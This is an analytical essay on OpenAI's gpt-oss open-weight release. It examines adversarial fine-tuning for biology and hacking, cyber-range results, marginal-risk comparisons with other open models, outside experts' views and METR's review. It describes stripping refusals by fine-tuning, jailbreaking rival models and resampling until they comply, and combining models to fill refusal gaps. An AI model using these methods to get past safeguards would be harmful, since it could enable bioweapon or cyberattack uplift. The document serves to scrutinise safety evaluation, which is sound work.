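The score triples between one attempt and twelve. After that it rises slowly, because only very hard challenges remain. It cannot exceed 75%, because the model cannot solve the last challenge however often it tries.

Wallace and colleagues used this idea to estimate how far persistence alone could take an attacker. They fitted a curve to their results on the professional challenges and calculated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. Their formula is

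pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

The formula treats the whole set as one challenge with a typical success rate *p*. The exponent α accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts. When α is 1, the attempts are independent, and when it is lower, each new attempt adds less. For example, with a success rate of 10%, a model would need about 13 attempts to reach 75% if α were 1, and about 173 if α were 0.5. The researchers do not give their values for *p* and α.

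The researchers call the estimate naive, and it has at least two weaknesses. OpenAI normally runs each challenge only 16 times, so a figure in the hundreds is probably far outside the range they measured. The formula also assumes that the score eventually reaches 100%. If some challenges are impossible for the model, as in the invented set, it could need far more than 367 attempts to reach 75%, or never reach it.

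What the target represents is also unclear. In the text, the researchers offer 75% only as an example. But in the caption of the chart showing the curve, they give the "professional human level" as 50% and say that reaching it would take hundreds of attempts. The caption does not fit well with the estimate for 75%, or with the researchers' statement that they had no human baseline for hacking.

What the estimate means in practice depends on the attack. Someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities can make hundreds of attempts in private, and with downloaded weights each attempt requires only computing time. But an attack on a company's live systems would probably set off alarms long before the 367th attempt. Wallace and colleagues draw the same distinction. The estimate is therefore reassuring about intrusions into well-monitored networks, but not about the search for new vulnerabilities,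 which is one of the activities the High threshold covers.

### Simulated networks

The simulated networks, which OpenAI calls cyber ranges, are closer to a real attack. The model gets a goal and access to one machine and has to find its own way to the target. OpenAI rated one of the five networks as medium difficulty and the others as light:

- Online Retailer (medium): the model has to move between several machines and exploit several weaknesses in a web shop, including leaked login details.
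- Simple Privilege Escalation: it has to gain greater powers on a machine in a small network by exploiting a configuration mistake.
- Basic C2: it has to set up a channel for controlling an isolated machine remotely.
- Azure SSRF: it has to trick a badly written web server into revealing cloud credentials and use them to reach another machine.
- Taint Shared Content: it has to carry out a fairly simple sequence of attacks, one after another.

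OpenAI tested the models on each network in three ways, giving them only the goal, the goal and a rough plan of the attack, or the goal and part of the code needed to carry it out. When given only the goal, every model scored 0%, including o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, even these networks are simpler than those of real companies.

The documents contradict each other about how the models performed when given the plan. In the card, OpenAI writes that no model could solve any of the networks "unaided or with hints". Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one model solved at least one network with the plan. They do not say which in the text.

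OpenAI may have carried the card's sentence over from an earlier document. In April, it used almost the same words about o3 and o4-mini, which it had tested on only two networks. Those models failed on both networks when given a plan but solved both when given part of the code. Three of the five networks used in August were new, and a model may have solved one of those three.

The contradiction does not affect the finding that no model could carry out a whole attack alone, but it leaves unclear how much gpt-oss would help someone who already knows something about hacking. If the model can follow a plan that it could not have made, a moderately skilled attacker could do the planning and leave the slow work to the model. Otherwise, it would be much less useful to them.

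### Why the hacking training helped so little

Biology training had helped mainly by removing refusals and improving browser use. Neither made much difference in hacking, where gpt-oss had no refusals to remove. o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so Wallace and colleagues used its ordinary version for comparison.

Browsing rarely helped the model. Even after OpenAI trained it to solve challenges with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something helpful by browsing in only 4%. OpenAI had blocked the websites with solutions, which left mostly general information that the model may already have known. A real attacker might gain more from browsing, for example by finding a published description of a flaw in the target's software.

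Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It misunderstood its tools' time limits, wasted time on slow commands, formatted tool calls incorrectly, and ignored parts of the plan it was given. It also abandoned working approaches too early and sometimes guessed the answer. More practice on hacking exercises does not necessarily fix these problems.

This explanation makes the result less reassuring in the longer term. The gpt-oss model mostly lacked persistence and good organisation, which developers of AI agents are always working to improve for ordinary commercial reasons. Outsiders can also compensate for some of these weaknesses with software that tracks time, checks the format of commands and restates the model's plan. If the model had lacked specialist knowledge instead, an attacker would have had to find that knowledge elsewhere.

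OpenAI's closed models improved quickly in cybersecurity. In March 2026, seven months after the gpt-oss release, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in that area. The gap between o3 and High had looked comfortable in the summer of 2025, but OpenAI's models closed it in less than a year. GPT-5.4 is a different and newer model, so this does not show that anyone could have raised gpt-oss to the same level.

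### AI self-improvement

For AI self-improvement, the card gives results only for the models as released, on three tests:

- SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software faults. OpenAI used 477 of its tasks.
- OpenAI PRs uses code changes that OpenAI's own employees have made. The model receives a description of the change and has to write the code, which then has to pass hidden tests.
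- PaperBench asks a model to reproduce recent AI research papers from scratch, including the experiments. OpenAI used ten of the twenty papers.

OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini remained the best models on all three. The gpt-oss models came closest on OpenAI PRs, where they were two points behind o4-mini. In April, OpenAI had reported scores of 39% for o4-mini and 44% for o3 on that test, and concluded that both models did badly on realistic, open-ended work and were below High. The gpt-oss models did no better, so the same conclusion is reasonable for them. To reach High, a model would have to perform roughly like a very capable mid-career research engineer, who would be expected to complete far more than 40% of the changes.

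This part of the card also has small inconsistencies. OpenAI reports here that o4-mini was one point ahead of o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but in the part on general performance it reports o3 one point ahead, at 69.1% to 68.1%. The description of OpenAI PRs refers to ChatGPT agent as the system doing the work, which is probably text from that product's card.

More significantly, Wallace and colleagues write that the card covers five self-improvement tests for both the released model and the anti-refusal version, but the card describes only three. It leaves out SWE-Lancer, a test based on paid freelance programming jobs, and a set of interview questions for research engineers. Its self-improvement section also does not mention the anti-refusal version. That version would probably have scored about the same, because models rarely refuse to fix software faults or reproduce research papers.

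## Comparison with existing open models and the decision to release

Before publishing the weights, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. It concluded that the answer to both was no. The second answer, unlike the first, depends on what other developers have published as well as on gpt-oss, so it can change from one month to the next.

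### The reasoning behind the release

OpenAI does not set out its argument step by step, but its documents together imply something like this:

1. A model that stays below High even after hostile modification is safe enough to publish without the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework would otherwise require.
2. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning came reasonably close to what a capable attacker could do.
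3. The fine-tuned model stayed below High.
4. People who want an unmonitored model for a biological attack can already download one from another developer.
5. On most biology tests, at least one of those models does about as well as gpt-oss.
6. The release therefore adds little to the existing danger.
7. The benefits of the release outweigh the danger it adds.

The framework requires only that the model stay below High. OpenAI also compared it with other open models, and Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company can do little once the weights are public. OpenAI does not state whether an unfavourable comparison would have stopped the release. It also does not define "significantly", so readers cannot tell how large a lead over other open models would have been too large.

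In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this combination of an absolute and a relative limit was the right rule for a company that had decided to publish weights, but only "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing".

OpenAI also seems to have applied the absolute limit differently to ChatGPT agent, which it had treated as High three weeks earlier purely as a precaution. The agent may have done better on the tests. But one might expect OpenAI to be more cautious with weights it cannot recall, and the card doesn't explain how OpenAI handled doubtful cases.

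### How the other open models scored

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, an update of the Chinese company's reasoning model. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the best closed models had pulled ahead of DeepSeek in the spring of 2025, and this update brought it close to them again. While OpenAI was still testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both Chinese models to the comparison.

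Wallace and colleagues describe the results as follows:

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with other open models |
|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Significantly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four written tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing; the other two not tested |

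OpenAI summarises the comparison differently in its two documents. In the card, OpenAI writes that on most tests an existing open model "comes near to matching" the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model is generally the most capable of the open models. They also report that another open model scores "at or near" gpt-oss on most tests, but there they are comparing it with the released version without a browser, which is weaker.

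Both summaries fit the results if a slight lead counts as near, because gpt-oss then has a clear lead on only one of OpenAI's four tests in the paper. In the card, OpenAI mentions that gpt-oss had the highest score on "select biosecurity evaluations" but does not name them, so someone who read only the card would not learn which test showed the clear lead.

TroubleshootingBench is only one of four tests, but gpt-oss's lead on it matters more than that suggests. The test uses unpublished procedures and measures practical troubleshooting, the weakness that kept gpt-oss below High. The other models came closest to gpt-oss on the long-form questions, which most strong models now answer well. So gpt-oss seems to have improved open models' abilities where they were weakest. It still scored below the experts' mark, and a statistically significant lead is not necessarily a large one, but this result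 is the best evidence against OpenAI's answer to its second question.

The timing of the tests also helped OpenAI's case for release. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, the most capable open model available at the time, and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. OpenAI then found in its own follow-up tests that Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were competitive. If it had finished testing before those models came out, its evidence would have shown gpt-oss ahead of the best open alternative, and it would have been harder to defend the conclusion that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Petropoulos and colleagues object that the comparison is "based on a moving target" and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision.

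### Which way the comparison is biased

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models. To get past their refusals on the long-form questions, it used jailbreak prompts and sampled repeatedly until some answers complied. Unlike gpt-oss, the other models mostly had no browser. To estimate what browsing would add, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that apparently runs on DeepSeek R1. SecureBio also gave R1-0528 a browser in some of its tests, but OpenAI warns that the browsing software made that comparison less certain.

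These differences understate what an attacker could do with the other models, so they exaggerate the lead of gpt-oss. Suppose fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 45% on a test and an unmodified rival scores 41%. If the same fine-tuning and browser would raise the rival's score by five points, to 46%, gpt-oss would offer an attacker nothing new. If they would raise it by only one point, gpt-oss would still lead by three points.

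The bias therefore strengthens OpenAI's conclusion wherever another model did about as well as gpt-oss, because that model was at a disadvantage. Most of the gain from adversarial fine-tuning in biology came from removing refusals and improving browsing, which an attacker could do with the other models too. The bias makes results harder to interpret where gpt-oss led. Its lead on TroubleshootingBench is probably not due to the setup alone, since even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the other models there, and a browser should help less with procedures that are not online.

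Random error is a separate problem. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their margins of error are several percentage points wide, which makes it hard to tell whether two models are comparable. If a test cannot distinguish a three-point lead from no lead, a difference "within noise" does not show that the models are equal, because one may still have a small lead.

OpenAI did not ask the second question for hacking. Mowshowitz writes that the company also cited Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 as comparable in cybersecurity, but the card compares gpt-oss with them only in biology. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, reasoning that even the most capable released models were well below High. In that area, OpenAI's case for release therefore depends entirely on the finding that gpt-oss stayed below the threshold.

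### Cost and ease of use

Test scores also don't measure the cost of running a model. Mowshowitz points out that gpt-oss is much smaller than its rivals, although he is unsure how much this matters for malicious use.

| | Total parameters | Active per token | 80 GB processors needed for the weights at 4.25 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | 1 |
| Qwen 3 (largest version) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 2 |
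| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | not given by Mowshowitz | 7 |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes every model is compressed as tightly as gpt-oss and ignores the extra memory a model needs while running. Even so, a person with one data-centre processor could run gpt-oss-120b, but would need further compression or slower hardware to run any of the others. Smaller models are also usually cheaper to fine-tune.

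A release can therefore add to the danger by making an existing capability available to more people, even if it doesn't improve on any existing score. Wallace and colleagues concede as a limitation that they judged marginal risk only by test scores, and that models might also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run or in how often they hallucinate. OpenAI didn't measure either effect, but gpt-oss's low running cost probably makes it more attractive to a poorly funded attacker, and its frequent factual errors probably make it less attractive.

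### How small steps add up

Measuring marginal risk makes sense because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But when every developer measures only how much risk its model adds beyond the best existing one, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

Imagine a biology test on which 60% indicates High capability. The best open model scores 40%, and developers consider a gain of three points too small to matter. Seven developers then release models in turn, each three points better than the last:

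| Release | Score | Gain over the best existing open model | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 46% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 49% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 52% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 55% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 6 | 58% | 3 points | 18 points |
| 7 | 61% | 3 points | 21 points |

Each developer can truthfully report that its model did not significantly advance the frontier, even though their combined advances have pushed open models past the threshold. If the test's margin of error is three points, a model that scores less than three points above the previous one is statistically indistinguishable from it.

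OpenAI's first question would stop the seventh release in this example, which is the main advantage of asking both questions. It works only if the developer about to cross the line asks it and measures capability accurately. Since OpenAI treats its own results as lower bounds, the model that scores 58% might already be over the line when someone finds a better way to use it. Developers could also measure their gains against the open models available at a fixed date, such as a year earlier, which would make the accumulated rise visible by the second or third release.

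Wallace and colleagues judge the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because otherwise a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any clear jump. If progress continues at a similar pace, they expect that even small open models may reach High. They write that continuing to release models safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

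Mowshowitz thought the gpt-oss release was one of these steps. As he saw it, OpenAI had made a model that was smaller, cheaper and more effective than its rivals, released it because it was better but not too much better, and "that process can then repeat". After looking at one of OpenAI's biology charts, he thought the gain might be substantial.

He then partly conceded the point. If Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are going to publish whatever they build, he wrote, OpenAI's small difference does not matter, because it does not cause the others to go further. A rule against any improvement would have to be a norm that everyone followed. This is a fair defence of OpenAI, but it depends on a claim about competitors' behaviour that OpenAI did not investigate. A developer that wants to stay ahead of gpt-oss may well release a stronger model sooner than it otherwise would.

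The steps can also follow each other quickly. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* describes open-weight models with frontier capabilities as arriving weekly. Most of them presumably do not set a new record in biology, but at that rate a developer that spends two months testing its model may finish with an outdated comparison with existing models.

### The benefits

OpenAI describes the benefits of releasing the models mostly in its announcement. It argues that open models help organisations that lack the money or flexibility to adopt closed ones, especially in poorer countries and sectors with few resources. Companies and governments can fine-tune the models on specialised material and run them on their own infrastructure, which keeps sensitive data in-house. OpenAI had tested such uses with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake. It also hoped that the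 models would speed up safety research and that American open models would spread AI based on democratic values.

Altman made a similar case when he announced the release, adding that people should be able to control and modify their own AI. "We believe far more good than bad will come from it," he wrote, and he gave health as an example. The test results support that example. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, compared with 59.8% for o3 and 50.1% for o4-mini. A clinic that cannot send patients' data abroad, or cannot pay for a closed model, could benefit from an open model with these capabilities.

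OpenAI also had its own reasons to release the models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, presented the release as a way for the company to get off the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret. These motives do not make the benefits less real, but OpenAI does not estimate how large they are or weigh them against the risks. Its claim that the benefits outweigh the risks is a judgement, and its tests cover only the risks.

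### What outside experts concluded

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there was a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, he guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but thought it would save more lives than it took in the long run. He tentatively supported the release, but was reluctant to endorse it strongly "because of the cost in lives".

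Most of the expected 2,000 deaths come from a very small chance of a very large disaster, so the figure is not a prediction of an attack that size. He had explained this reasoning two months earlier in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, about models that can definitely help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly by raising the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so a 0.1-point increase would account for only 30,000 expected deaths a year. His total therefore implies either an increase of about 0.3 points or some chance of a much worse pandemic.

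Greenblatt does not show how he got from 100,000 to 2,000. Multiplying 100,000 by his 25% chance that gpt-oss is High gives 25,000 a year. His estimate is far lower, presumably in large part because other open models would have given attackers similar help anyway. He writes that the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer or if other developers were always at least as careful. His tolerance for the release therefore depends largely on the same comparison with existing models that OpenAI made.

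His reasons for accepting such harm are quite different from OpenAI's. He values each life lost at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. (2,000 deaths would cost $2 billion to $20 billion, which the ordinary benefits might more easily outweigh.) The deciding factor for him is the risk that people lose control of much more powerful AI, which he puts at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies fine-tune a model freely and study its internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these effects reduce the risk of losing control enough to justify the deaths.

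Someone who thinks that loss of control is unlikely, or that governments and companies will handle it well, has little reason to accept this trade. Greenblatt himself writes that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. One reader of his earlier post objected that safety researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, OpenAI could have provided much of the research benefit by releasing only gpt-oss-20b. Another participant replied that researchers also used a 70-billion-parameter model, and predicted that they would increasingly use somewhat bigger ones.

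Greenblatt agreed with OpenAI that gpt-oss was not much more helpful for biological attacks than other open models. But he thought the absolute level of risk mattered more, because a rule based on comparisons leads to a race to the bottom. He therefore accepted the release because of its benefits, but he doubted the finding that was supposed to make it permissible.

The researcher David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was less comfortable with open weights in general. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to have acted "as responsibly as possible; a very low bar". He thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful than the unmonitored models that other companies already provided, but added that those models "can already enable bioterrorism". Manheim thus accepts OpenAI's comparison but gives a reason to find it less reassuring. If existing open models are dangerous, a new model that only matches them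 is dangerous too, even if withholding it would not help much.

Mowshowitz ultimately opposed the release, mainly because he expected Chinese companies to copy OpenAI's methods and train on the models' reasoning. He called it a "huge mistake" even leaving aside the risk of direct misuse. So three fairly well-informed observers largely accepted that OpenAI had tested the model responsibly but disagreed about the decision to release it.

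### From a decision to a claim about harm

For the ICLR version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues replaced the abstract's statement about OpenAI's decision with one saying they believe the release does limited new harm. The abstract still makes the same comparisons with o3 and other open models, so it gives no new result to support the change.

The body of the August version already describes the marginal risk as small, but there the researchers surrounded that conclusion with warnings about noise and unmeasured factors. The later wording moves the conclusion into the summary that most people will read. The earlier wording was also more informative in one respect, because it told readers that the tests had played a part in the decision to release.

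### Open models since August 2025

If Raschka's estimate is right, the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was about as capable as the best closed models at the start of September. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates all three models in the family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had never before given this rating to the smaller members of a family. If general ability is any guide to ability in biology, the best open models have probably reached the level that OpenAI treats as High. This inference may be wrong, because a model can be strong at programming and reasoning but weaker in biology, especially if its developer filtered the training data.

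The evidence in hacking is more direct, since Z.ai has published GLM-5.3, the model that it trained specifically to find vulnerabilities.

OpenAI reused four of its biology tests for GPT-5.6, so we can estimate how gpt-oss would have fared by 2026 standards.

| Test | Threshold in July 2026 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Best GPT-5.6 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Probably above | 55.5% |
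| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Below | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | 48.0% |

The entry for gpt-oss in virology is a guess, based on its rough equality with o3 across SecureBio's tests and o3's score of 43.8% on the full virology test. (OpenAI now describes the 54% mark on ProtocolQA as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, as Wallace and colleagues did, which suggests that the gpt-oss card mislabelled it.)

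The best GPT-5.6 scores passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated the models as High as a precaution, though it thought two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative. gpt-oss would probably have passed only one threshold, so OpenAI's original answer to its first question also looks defensible by the later standard. A model can now be treated as High even if it falls short on ProtocolQA, which METR had considered especially important to the High rating in 2025.

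OpenAI does not appear to have released another general-purpose open-weight language model since gpt-oss. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes several new closed models but no open one. In August 2026, it still used gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its new chip (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). In 2026, a user on the company's forum asked for a successor with 48 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of GPT-5.5 (*Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*).

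Such a model would be hard to reconcile with the test OpenAI set itself in 2025. GPT-5.5 scored even higher than GPT-5.6 on TroubleshootingBench, and a successor with much of its ability could easily reach High. OpenAI protects GPT-5.6 with systems that scan conversations and can block unsafe answers as the model writes them, and it reserves the most sensitive capabilities for trusted users. None of these safeguards would cover a similar model run from downloaded weights.

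An open model as capable as Luna might now add little to what the best Chinese models already offer, so it could pass the comparison with existing models, but OpenAI would have to rate it High and could not protect it adequately. A model weak enough to stay below High after hostile fine-tuning would pass both tests, but it would be well behind the best open models, and few developers would have much reason to choose it except for its size or cost.

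## What the outside reviewers asked for and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI had an interest in releasing gpt-oss, and it designed most of the tests of the model's dangers, ran them and judged the results. It asked three outside reviewers to critique its fine-tuning method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI changed both the training data and the tests on their advice. METR also asked what results would qualify a model as High, but OpenAI did not give it the thresholds.

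### A review before the experiment

OpenAI first tried its method on o4-mini, and the reviewers saw the results. METR received an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in a one-hour session and submitted recommendations, and METR's also went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. After that, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

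This order meant that OpenAI could still change the experiment. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, recommends reviewing methods early for this reason. It also warns that such a review cannot catch mistakes in running the tests. If faulty software had cut off gpt-oss's answers, for example, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing, because the transcripts they saw came from o4-mini.

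In the card, OpenAI writes that it engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" its method. "Validate" is a stronger word than METR's own statement supports. METR lists improvements and checks whether OpenAI made them, but it does not conclude that the method finds the worst case.

### Limits on what the reviewers could ask and publish

OpenAI told the reviewers that a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk and would help draw out dangerous capabilities or add tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. That was enough time to add training data or rerun a test, but it would hardly have been enough for a laboratory trial with novices.

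METR did not assess the merits of publishing the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider people with more resources than the attacker in the paper. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. This omission matters because the start-up might accidentally make the model more dangerous while using it much as OpenAI hoped companies would.

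METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its statement to OpenAI for approval. The review led to one material edit but did not change METR's conclusions. In discussing OpenAI's criteria for High capability, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because the company treats the content of drafts as confidential.

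The edit concerns the recommendation that METR considered least well addressed. Because of the edit, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's account of its criteria became clearer or vaguer between the draft and the published paper. METR did disclose that it had removed material and what the material was about.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published four weeks after METR's statement, includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpt on publication gives OpenAI a right of written approval that isn't limited to those two grounds. The excerpts also define the assessor's own work and the contract's terms as OpenAI's confidential information. Under one excerpt, most of the confidentiality obligations end after two years.

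OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR does not say in its statement whether it was paid for this review. The contract excerpts are only illustrative, so METR's terms may have differed.

### What OpenAI changed

METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about elicitation, meaning ways to get the most capability out of the model, and six were about additional tests. There were also three requests for information and one suggested safeguard. METR marked six of the 17 as high-urgency:

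| METR's request | OpenAI's response, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and reran all models |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Provided a chart for one test |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Described the attacker in the paper |
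| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Showed results for the anti-refusal version and explained its training |
| Give clear criteria for High capability, and justify them | Partly addressed |

The advice on laboratory troubleshooting had the largest effect. Besides the new training data, OpenAI credits the review with its decision to add TroubleshootingBench, a test that no model could have seen online. The test produced some of the most important evidence for and against release.

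It is harder to tell how much the new training data mattered, because Wallace and colleagues do not compare runs with and without it. OpenAI writes in the card that it tested such data "to confirm no harmful uplift". This is an odd aim for an experiment meant to make the model as dangerous as possible, though OpenAI may have been describing the result.

OpenAI addressed METR's request about attackers less fully than METR's verdict of "implemented" suggests. METR had asked about "low-resource actors", but the attacker in the paper has strong training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, which is low-resource only compared with a large AI company. The paper does not estimate what someone could achieve with $10,000, for example. OpenAI acknowledges part of this gap in the card's appendix, where it leaves cost estimates for later.

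OpenAI did more on test-time compute than METR acknowledges. The paper includes a test-time compute chart for the tacit-knowledge biology test and two for hacking. But the biology test is multiple-choice, and the model's main weakness was in tests where it had to write its own answers.

On refusals, the charts show the original model beside the anti-refusal version, so readers can see how much of a gain comes from removing refusals alone. (OpenAI's appendix calls this step "naughtification", apparently an internal nickname.)

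Some other changes were less complete than they sound. OpenAI says it adopted the advice to move to the final, 322-question version of SecureBio's virology test. But the card's results section still describes an older set of 350 questions, and Wallace and colleagues used only the 101 questions without images. OpenAI also says it clarified how it calculated the experts' marks, but its two documents still label the 54% mark on ProtocolQA differently.

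### The urgent advice OpenAI declined

OpenAI declined three recommendations that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. The model card explains why but does not name the reviewers who made them. None of the three is among METR's six high-urgency items, so they seem to have come from SecureBio or Kang.

One of the outside reviewers' recommendations was to use best-of-N on all the tests, which means having the model produce several answers and then having it, or another model, pick the best one. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this work elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating all the tests.

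That is a fair answer for hacking, where OpenAI tried the technique and gained no more than four percentage points. It is much less convincing for biology, where Wallace and colleagues tried only a vote among repeated answers to multiple-choice questions. Unlike a vote, best-of-N suits answers written in the model's own words, and the researchers list a version of it among the methods that might have raised their scores.

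Suppose, for example, that a model finds the fault in a procedure on 25% of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts, there is a 90% chance that at least one is right. If it then picks one of its answers at random, it still scores 25%, but if it always recognises the right one, it scores 90%. Nobody can know where gpt-oss falls between these extremes without running the test. The two troubleshooting tests together had only 160 questions, so running them would probably have taken little compute compared with the training.

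OpenAI's later advice also counts against its decision. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which OpenAI published, describes avoidable under-elicitation as a "measurement failure". It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which letting a model use ten times as many tokens improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%.

The reviewers also recommended measuring what an attacker could do with gpt-oss and a closed model together, using the closed model for the questions it answers and gpt-oss for those it refuses. For example, on a test of 100 questions, a closed model might refuse 30 and get 42 of the others right. gpt-oss might get only 40 right overall, but these could include 12 of the 30 that the closed model refused. Someone using both would then get 54 right, 12 more than with the closed model alone, even though gpt-oss is the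 weaker model.

OpenAI replied that closed models had not refused its harmless substitute questions, so gpt-oss would have had almost no gaps to fill. The exception was the long-form questions on biological threats, which other open models already answered about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore lost little by declining. But the lack of refusals also points to a limit of the tests, because an attacker would eventually have to ask questions that a closed model does refuse.

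The last of the three was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. METR, by contrast, treated this test as especially important because it was the only biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If a model had to beat them on every test to count as High, ProtocolQA alone had kept o3 below the threshold, and an error in the test could have changed o3's classification.

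The two views are compatible, since a test can decide the outcome and still be a poor basis for it. METR asked OpenAI to make the test more reliable and justify its use, while the other advice was to remove it. Under a rule that required a model to pass every test, removing this one would have made a High rating more likely. o3 would have passed all the remaining tests, and gpt-oss might have too.

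Keeping the test therefore favoured the release, but OpenAI had a sound reason for keeping it. It argued that ProtocolQA measured something its other tests did not, and that removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, so the verdict no longer depended on one test of this skill. Its further argument was weaker. It said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release, but a company has good reason to settle its criteria before it publishes weights it cannot recall.

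### The unpublished thresholds

METR recommended that OpenAI specify which results would lead it to classify a model as High, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. OpenAI counts the recommendation as implemented because it clarified its criteria and explained why it was keeping ProtocolQA. METR considers the recommendation only partly addressed.

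METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. This time OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Scientists pre-register a study by recording, before they see the data, what result will count for or against their hypothesis, so that they cannot change the criteria later. But OpenAI did not tell METR what its thresholds were or how it had chosen and registered them.

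In the card, OpenAI clearly identifies a threshold for only one biology test, TroubleshootingBench, where it calls the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% an "indicative threshold". For the other biology tests, it reports human scores without saying whether they are thresholds too.

Even if every human score in the card were a threshold, readers would not know how OpenAI combines them. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the human marks on two tests, missed them on two and fell between two marks on the tacit-knowledge test, so its rating would depend on the rule:

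| Possible rule for a High rating | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| Beat the mark on at least one test | High |
| Beat the mark on most of the five tests | High if the tacit-knowledge mark is 63%, below High if it is 80% |
| Beat the mark on every test | Below High |

These rules are only illustrations. o3 was rated below High even though it missed the experts' mark only on ProtocolQA, so OpenAI's actual rule either required more than a majority or used some thresholds higher than the experts' marks.

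Readers also cannot check whether OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw the results, which pre-registration is meant to let them do. This matters most for TroubleshootingBench, a new test with no earlier standard for comparison. OpenAI may well have chosen the 80th percentile before it tested any model, but outsiders have to rely on its account.

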